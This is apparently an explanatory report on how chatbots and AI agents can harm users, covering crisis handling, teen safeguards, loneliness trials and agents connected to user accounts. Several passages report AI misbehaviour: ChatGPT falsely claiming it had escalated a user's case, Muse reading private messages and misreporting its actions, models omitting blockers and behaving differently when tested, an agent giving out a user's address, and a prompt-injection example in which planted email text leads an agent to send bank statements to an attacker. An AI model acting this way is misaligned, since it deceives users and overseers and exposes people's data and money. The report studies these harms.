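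Building a chatbot for mental health doesn't guarantee a better reply to a user in crisis. Scienceline (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them meant for mental health care, on messages from a suicidal user. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that none met the full standard for responding to a crisis.

### The Brooks transcripts

A classifier runs separately from the model, so it can catch conversations in which the model has gone wrong. But flagging a conversation protects users only if the flag leads to further action.

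In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted nearly a month. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler ran the tools afterwards, so his analysis shows that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not whether it was using the tools on live conversations at the time.

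When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation, and later said the conversation had been marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He complained that this was not an answer and received a generic message about hallucination. Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who handle an enormous number of messages and are often unprepared for users in crisis.

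His remedies include giving ChatGPT an accurate list of its own features and staffing the support team properly, neither of which requires a more capable model. A more capable model might be less likely to make up a reporting system, but it still could not have reached a reviewer unless OpenAI had built a way to do so.

### Routing and banners

The clearest case of a company using a stronger model as a safeguard comes from OpenAI. In September 2025, it began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

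Routing flagged conversations to a reasoning model could bring only a small benefit, since extra reasoning made little difference in Moore and colleagues' replays. Routing also depends on the classifier, because conversations it doesn't flag stay with the ordinary model.

A crisis banner depends less on the model's judgment, since the app can show a hotline number whatever the reply says. Transluce found that banners were the main protection present in the apps but missing from the developer interface. The ChatGPT Health test showed that banners are unreliable too.

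### Recognizing a child

ChatGPT turns on its teen settings for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 at sign-up. For users who claim to be adults, OpenAI predicts their age from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. If OpenAI wrongly classifies an adult as a teenager, the adult can prove their age through an outside service.

The institute's testers tried to trigger this prediction from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

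OpenAI told Axios that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It said users get some added protection in the meantime. A seven-day test can't show that age prediction never works, but a week is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version. The model had already identified the user's age, so a more capable model would not have solved this problem.

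Parental controls have other weak points. A parent must link their account to the teen's, and the teen can unlink it at any time. Once linked, parents can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice mode and saved memories, but they cannot read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Testers got around quiet hours by changing the device's time zone.

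### What teen mode changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, in the middle of the institute's testing, so the institute could compare results from before and after the launch. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
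|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%, and less for suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT did not generally give instructions for self-harm, and it refused sexual roleplay.

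The new settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored replies.

OpenAI objected that the tests do not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true if banners appeared more often while replies named hotlines less often, or if the total rose because more teenagers used ChatGPT.

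### Alerts to parents and friends

OpenAI can notify a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's by email, text message or push notification when its systems detect serious danger. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who take the company's announcements at face value will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who believes this may watch less closely, just as users who trust a chatbot's answers may stop checking them.

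To find out how much it takes to trigger an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and became explicit within the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived.

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the researchers hadn't waited long enough, because linking takes several hours to become active. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's head, Tom Siegel, answered that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

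The objection weakens the result considerably. If six accounts had been linked long enough, for example, a system that sent an alert 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of sending none. The tests therefore cannot show that alerts never work on new accounts, but they are good evidence against relying on the alerts.

The Youth AI Safety Institute received four alerts in its longer tests, in which two linked accounts sent hundreds of crisis messages over several weeks. The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single message. This is plausible but rests on very few alerts.

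Adults can opt in to a similar safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how a user nominates a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat.

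For people without a linked contact, the safeguards mostly end with encouragement and a hotline number. In September 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A company could catch more crises by setting its classifier to flag weaker signs. But few users are in serious danger, so even a small error rate among the rest produces many false alarms.

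Suppose 1 million teenagers have linked accounts, and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. The table compares three invented classifiers:

- The *sensitive* one catches 90% of the teenagers in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the others.
- The *strict* one is the same program with a higher threshold. It catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%.
- The *improved* one is a better program that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

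| | Sensitive | Strict | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger and flagged | 900 | 600 | 900 |
| In danger and missed | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 500 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 55% | 47% |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | 1,815 hours | 183 hours | 317 hours |

The sensitive classifier correctly identifies 99% of the teenagers who are safe, yet it raises 11 false alarms for every real case. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, and a more capable model may well make a better classifier, so progress in AI could directly lower the risk to users here.

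The right threshold also depends on the safeguard. Unnecessary hotline numbers do little harm, although people may stop reading them. The institute's clinicians judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD, an attention disorder, needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27. A message to a parent can do more damage, even when the concern behind it is correct. One of the testers' fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

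OpenAI has said that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent, in a blog post quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The institute suspects that OpenAI's system waits for repeated signs of trouble. If so, the system makes the opposite trade-off in practice, because waiting reduces false alarms but misses the teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

The institute contrasts ChatGPT with mental health apps for teenagers, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have an easier task in one respect, because a larger share of their users is likely to be in danger. If 50,000 of the million teenagers were in danger instead of 1,000, 83% of the sensitive classifier's flags would be correct instead of 8%.

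### The people who review the flags

Human reviewers can remove false alarms before anyone receives them, if there are enough reviewers. With each reviewer working 40 hours a week, the sensitive classifier would need about 45 people and the strict one about five. A company that hires too few must either raise the threshold, and miss more crises, or let cases wait.

OpenAI says that trained people review every notice to a trusted contact and that it tries to do so in under an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, however, describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. The two accounts may describe different queues, since a company could review trusted-contact cases quickly while other flagged conversations wait.

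Outsiders can't easily tell how well these safeguards work. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is partly funded by makers of products it assesses, complains that OpenAI has released no safety data on individual teen features. A target time is less informative than figures on how many flags reviewers receive, how long they take and how many crises they discover too late.

A better model does not by itself make reviewers' work easier. If a better chatbot attracts twice as many users and nothing else changes, reviewers have twice as many flags to read.

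### Character.AI and Grok

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, including romantic ones, and became popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established whether the chatbot caused his death.

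The company first added safeguards around the chats, including parental controls in March 2025. That November it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. It said it was responding partly to questions from regulators.

The ban aimed to end minors' exposure to companion chats, which did not require making the model safer or less capable. Minors would also lose whatever comfort or enjoyment they got from the chats. The ban's success depends on whether the company can recognize children who claim to be adults, a problem OpenAI also faces with age prediction.

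Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a different kind of harm. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X began asking it to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some pictures showed children. X first restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Days later it announced a block for all users, including subscribers, on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

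The first limit reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, and the second was meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Neither required a less capable image model. Google and OpenAI had image editors at least as capable, but had not connected them to a social network where anyone could request an edit of a stranger's photo and see the result in the replies. Most of the victims were the people in the photos, so the episode is better evidence of harm to the public than of risk to chatbot users.

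Independent risk ratings also differ among products whose underlying models are similarly capable. In early assessments, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated Claude a moderate risk, ChatGPT 5 a high risk and Grok an unacceptable risk.

### Legal duties on companion chatbots

At least two US states now require a crisis protocol. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this every three hours in a continuing conversation.

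California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bans companion chatbots that lack a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

Neither law sets a minimum share of crises that a company must catch. From July 2027, companies will have to report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Without an estimate of how many users needed a referral, the state will not be able to tell from that total how many the safeguards missed.

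## Which users are at risk, and how use changes the risk

"Eat less and exercise more" is sensible advice for most people who ask a chatbot how to lose weight, but it could seriously harm someone recovering from anorexia. Researchers can study such differences by keeping the chatbot the same and changing the user, or how much the user talks to it. These studies give evidence about users' vulnerability and exposure, which a new model does not automatically reduce.

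### One answer for different people

For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money that contained no personal details. Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice then invented people who might have asked these questions, describing each with 14 facts. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

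OpenAI's o3 model graded the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the invented people.

| Person the grader had in mind | Typical safety score |
|---|---|
| A generic user | 5 (safe) |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | About 5 for money, 4 for health |
| High vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The answers were the same throughout, so the fall from 5 to 3 comes entirely from what the grader knew about the user. A safety test that assumes a generic user therefore mostly measures the risk to people with few problems.

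Users could try to close this gap by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five of the 14 facts to each question. They chose either the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety or those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap.

The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbots, because the grader had at least nine facts that they lacked. No adviser can account for an illness that nobody has mentioned, but a good one asks for relevant details, since people often leave them out, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. No human experts checked o3's grades on a large scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it appeared for all three models and for advice on both health and money.

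### When reassurance makes things worse

Some people can come to harm from a reply that is both kind and true. Obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) brings unwanted thoughts, difficulty in tolerating doubt, and rituals that relieve the doubt for a while. A chatbot can become one of those rituals:

1. A user touches a door handle and asks whether they could have caught a disease.
2. The chatbot correctly answers that the risk is tiny.
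3. The user feels relieved and learns that asking brings relief.
4. The doubt returns, perhaps about whether they washed for long enough, and they ask again.

The first answer would settle the matter for most people, but for this user each answer makes the next question more likely, and the habit of checking persists. Effective treatment instead helps the person face the fear without performing the ritual. Greater accuracy alone wouldn't help, because the chatbot was right every time. A better chatbot would acknowledge the anxiety but stop offering guarantees.

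Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for such patterns. They created 30 simulated users by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD, and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) with six things a user might seek, such as agreement, reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, and an AI judge scored every reply. The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, includes the simulated users' instructions in its supplement. One OCD user, for example, was told to seek guarantees whenever doubt returned.

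The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They also did better when users wanted reassurance than when users wanted an emotional bond with the chatbot or praise for an extreme state.

Risk also depended on the combination of a user's condition and what they wanted from the chatbot. A wish to have symptoms glorified was especially risky in depression, a wish to play them down in mania, and a wish to depend on the chatbot in psychosis. A single safety score for a model would hide these differences. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found signs that reducing one kind of risk can increase another. For instance, a chatbot that withheld all comfort would never reinforce an OCD loop, but it would serve someone in despair poorly.

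Newer models were significantly safer than older ones, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average score of the nine chatbots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the simulated users, which might have given it an advantage. Possible bias in the judge toward its own company's models is a smaller worry, because scores from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model had a correlation of 0.9. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated users were trying to draw out bad behavior, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against treating the results as rates of bad behavior in ordinary use.

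### Long conversations

The SIM-VAIL chatbots tended to behave worse as a conversation went on, and the decline was steepest in conversations involving mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the chatbot recovered after behaving badly. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer. Since only that reply differed at the start, this is good evidence that one bad reply helps cause the next.

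These conversations lasted ten turns at most, far shorter than the ones in which real users have spiraled. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. A chatbot might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a dangerous answer many messages later. In Moore and colleagues' replays, GPT-5.4 did worse with 350 extra messages of history, which suggests that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared by 2026.

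Long use would raise a person's risk even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. Someone who receives 20 replies has a 2% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and someone who receives 1,000 has a 63% chance. If a new model is one-tenth as likely to give a harmful reply, the heavy user's chance falls to about 10%. But if that user likes the new model enough to send ten times as many messages, the chance is 63% again. In reality, harmful replies cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people would receive one than this calculation implies.

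### Heavy use and loneliness

A chatbot could also harm people by taking up time they would have spent with others, even if no single reply is bad. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI looked for such effects in a four-week randomized trial with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

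In the revised analysis, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness or the other main outcomes. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whichever version they had. News reports could therefore truthfully link heavy use to loneliness, but nobody was assigned to light or heavy use, so the randomized part of the trial doesn't support the claim that heavy use *causes* loneliness.

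Loneliness could also cause heavy chatbot use, rather than result from it. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, but lonely people use them for an hour a day and everyone else for ten minutes. A survey would still find that heavy users are much lonelier. Events such as divorce could also produce the link by leaving people both lonely and in need of advice.

Following people over time helps a little, because researchers can see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The answer depended on the measure:

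- With a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later.
- With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more later, but using chatbots did not predict a later loss of connection.

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may also make them lonelier, so a lonely person could get caught in a cycle. But the analyses were exploratory, and the broader, more stable measure supports only the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots.

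Another year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing among Character.AI users, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but such a correction cannot rule out that some other change in a person's life, such as losing a close friend, led to both more chatbot use and lower wellbeing.

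### Trials that changed how much people used AI

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Two trials from 2026 randomized chatbot use, one by adding it and the other by taking it away.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they enjoyed the conversations. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists real-life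 contact among the outcomes the researchers planned to measure.

This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with chatbots can cause loneliness, but the harm may be small. With about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of less than 0.04 standard deviations could be statistically significant. The participants also talked about themselves every day, as instructed. People who use a chatbot only when they want to might react differently.

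The other trial took AI away from people who already used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person. They were still less lonely in a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, although only about 70% of participants answered it. Their general wellbeing, mood and working hours did not measurably change.

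Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes and ideas for work. This suggests that greater capability could harm users even if every reply is excellent, because people have less reason to ask each other when a chatbot's answers are better. However, Zhao and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker models, so nobody has shown that the effect grows with capability.

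The trial probably left out the people who depend on AI most, because participants had agreed to give it up for $40 a week. They also knew which group they were in, and someone who expects a break from technology to help may report feeling better. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), though a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

People in the study who had used ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more from giving it up, perhaps because it had become a larger part of their routines. Those who spent more time on it each day did not benefit more, which complicates the idea that more use means more harm.

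### Warmth, memory and personal topics

Chatbots also differ in how much they act like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 UK adults that isolated this behaviour. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, described feelings and showed personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

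At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. But people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to like the chatbot less but miss it more, a pattern that resembles dependence but isn't a diagnosis of it.

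Warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing, but the topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone, because that group was no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, while the political group was better off. The comparison with people who had only one conversation is weaker evidence, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

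Memory had little effect on participants. Some had a model that could use their earlier chats, and they clearly noticed. It made the chatbot seem a little more like a friend but had almost no effect on attachment and none on wellbeing. A month of short chats may be too little to show what happens when a chatbot remembers years of personal things users have told it.

The trial also provides one of the better arguments that newer chatbots are riskier. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was approaching the level that produced the most attachment. Capability rose over the same years, but it cannot explain the differences between the five versions, which all came from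 the same model.

### Where chatbots help

A fair account of the risk must also include the people chatbots help. Dozens of randomized trials have tested chatbots built to support mental health. Across 26 trials in adolescents and young adults, these chatbots reduced distress by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the median to about the 36th percentile of distress. The average benefit was similar in 14 trials of generative AI chatbots, at 0.30, but the margin of error reached almost to zero. Even chatbots that follow fixed scripts reduced depression slightly, so a chatbot doesn't have to be very capable to help.

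These averages are poor evidence about rare harms. A trial with 200 chatbot users has about a 2% chance of including a case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. The averages also come from products with a specific purpose, and a general chatbot used for comfort may work differently.

General conversation can relieve loneliness for a while. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. In a further study, people who talked to the chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

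The benefit looks smaller when chatbots are compared with alternatives. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week trial in which 296 first-year students each texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

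The short experiments and the French trial don't necessarily contradict each other. A chatbot conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening and still make them less likely to call a friend that week. For a housebound person with no friend to call, the same conversation might not replace any human contact.

### Isolation, age and the limits of the evidence

That last possibility is untested, and surveys suggest that isolated people may do worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes companion chatbots as a "social snack" that briefly relieves loneliness but lacks the ingredients of lasting wellbeing. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The size of a person's social network, a tendency toward negative emotions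 and problematic use were better predictors. The same amount of use may therefore affect a person with many friends differently from a person with none.

There is even less evidence about age. Younger adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more likely to have used AI for companionship. The odds fell by about 2% for each year of age, so a 40-year-old's odds were about two thirds of a 20-year-old's. This difference in exposure does not show that the same conversation harms a younger person more. The large trials of general chatbots enrolled adults, so they provide no direct evidence about the children whom age checks are supposed to protect.

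Researchers can't randomly assign people to be isolated or 13 years old, but they could randomize chatbot use among both isolated people and people with many friends, then compare the effects. No one has done this yet. The existing evidence for each factor follows.

| Factor | Support from experiments | What rests on correlations or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health condition and what the user seeks | Both change how chatbots treat simulated users | How much more often real users with these conditions come to harm |
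| Long conversations | Replies get worse in simulations and replays | Whether length itself causes crises in real users |
| Regular use | Daily personal chats increased loneliness; a two-week break reduced it slightly | Whether heavy use does more harm than moderate use |
| Warmth | Increases attachment, with no measurable effect on wellbeing in a month | Effects over years |
| Memory | Little effect in a month | Effects over years |
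| Personal topics | Slightly worse emotional health than political topics in one trial, no significant effect in another | Effects on people who seek such conversations themselves |
| Isolation | None | Lonely people use chatbots more and may fare worse |
| Age | None | Younger adults seek companionship from AI more often |

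## Chatbots that act on a user's accounts

By late 2026, some chatbots could sign in to a shop's website and file a customer's refund claim, instead of only advising the customer to ask for a refund. Developers call a system an agent if it works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent can spend people's money or give away their address before they know about it, whereas a text-only chatbot can harm people only through what they believe and do after reading its answer.

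Agents are the best argument that stronger AI is more dangerous for ordinary users. As AI becomes more capable, companies offer to connect it to users' accounts and users agree, because few people would give inbox access to a program that can't do simple tasks. That access makes new kinds of harm possible. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that the more an agent can do on a user's behalf, the more useful and the more dangerous it becomes.

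OpenAI's recent products show how capability leads to access. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI used it to launch personal agents called Dots for Pro subscribers, and in December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Samir Ahmed, who led the work, credited progress in the models' capability and efficiency.

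A better agent could do more harm if its user trusts it with more actions. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older agent gets 5% of important actions wrong, so its user trusts it with only two a month. It makes a harmful error about once every ten months. A newer agent gets 0.5% wrong, and the user trusts it with 60 actions a month. Each action is ten times less likely to go wrong, but the user now suffers a harmful error about every three months.

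The extra harm, however, depends on the user choosing to delegate more actions. If the user had still delegated only two a month, the newer agent would have made one harmful error in about eight years. Access to users' accounts can also grow while capability stays the same. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots on the existing Astra model less than a day after delaying a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Subscribers who connected their accounts that week took on new risks even though the model was no more capable than before.

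### What Dots and Muse can reach

Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users connect their apps and choose what the dot may do on its own, and they can pause it at any time. On the Plus and Pro plans, users must be at least 18.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price after the user buys it. The dot detects the lower price, checks whether the store matches prices and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz reports that dots can also sign in to websites through password managers, and that Plus subscribers in the US can use Wallet, a feature that completes purchases in ChatGPT with their approval. Separately, OpenAI has let some ChatGPT subscribers connect all their financial accounts to get personal advice,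 which worried the privacy and security specialists in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*.

Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a Meta vice president explains that Muse can connect to email, Facebook, Instagram, and a user's car or home, and can write its own connections to other services. Meta's staff had tested Muse by giving it their inboxes and calendars and letting it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned".

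Agents like these can harm their users in three main ways. They can make mistakes, they can go beyond the task or misreport what they did, and outsiders can trick them. (Rescorla also considers a malicious AI company, which could misuse everything its agent has access to.)

### Mistakes and unclear permission

Some mistakes are entirely the agent's, such as booking the wrong date, but others start with an unclear request. Rescorla points out that people struggle to give precise instructions even in programming and law, where precision is part of the job. Someone who tells an agent to sell a bicycle may not have thought about whether the agent can give buyers the seller's home address.

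Matt Robb, an early Muse user, had this problem when he asked it to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb didn't realize that anyone was coming. Even if he had canceled the sale, the buyer would still have known his address. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on approval it already had. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) described the case three weeks later.

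More capable models seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind. In tests that imitated web browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But a user who gave Astra more than twice as many tasks would lose that benefit.

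### Doing more than the task and reporting less

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse looked through a second user's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. This loss of privacy is also permanent. The false account adds a separate danger, because users who don't know about a breach can't disconnect the agent or warn their friends. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people give them access to a lot of personal data.

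OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behavior "blocker deception".

Suppose an agent tries to file a refund request, the store's website rejects the receipt, and the agent reports only that it has dealt with the matter. The user may not learn of the rejection until after the deadline. With a text-only chatbot, the user would have filed the request themselves and seen it fail.

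The omissions do not follow a steady trend. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at mentioning a broken search tool, but the GPT-6.2 models regressed. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that they reflect the models' tendencies rather than a limit on their abilities.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is skeptical of the good results and expects tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, its behavior in real use may have improved less than OpenAI measured. But that bias would tend to hide omissions, so it can't easily explain why they increased, which makes the increase more believable than the improvements.

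### How outsiders can trick an agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider plants text in a web page, email or file, and an agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. The attack works because, as Rescorla explains, the user's request and the material the agent is working on reach the model as a single stream. Markers separate the parts, but the model can still confuse them. In Fortune (2025), George Chalhoub of University College London says that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

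An example from OpenAI involves bank statements:

1. A user gives an agent access to their email so that it can carry out a task.
2. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains misleading text.
3. The text tricks the agent into looking for the user's bank statements.
4. The agent finds them and sends them to the attacker.

The user has done nothing careless beyond giving the agent access to the inbox. Without that access, a chatbot could not find or send the statements.

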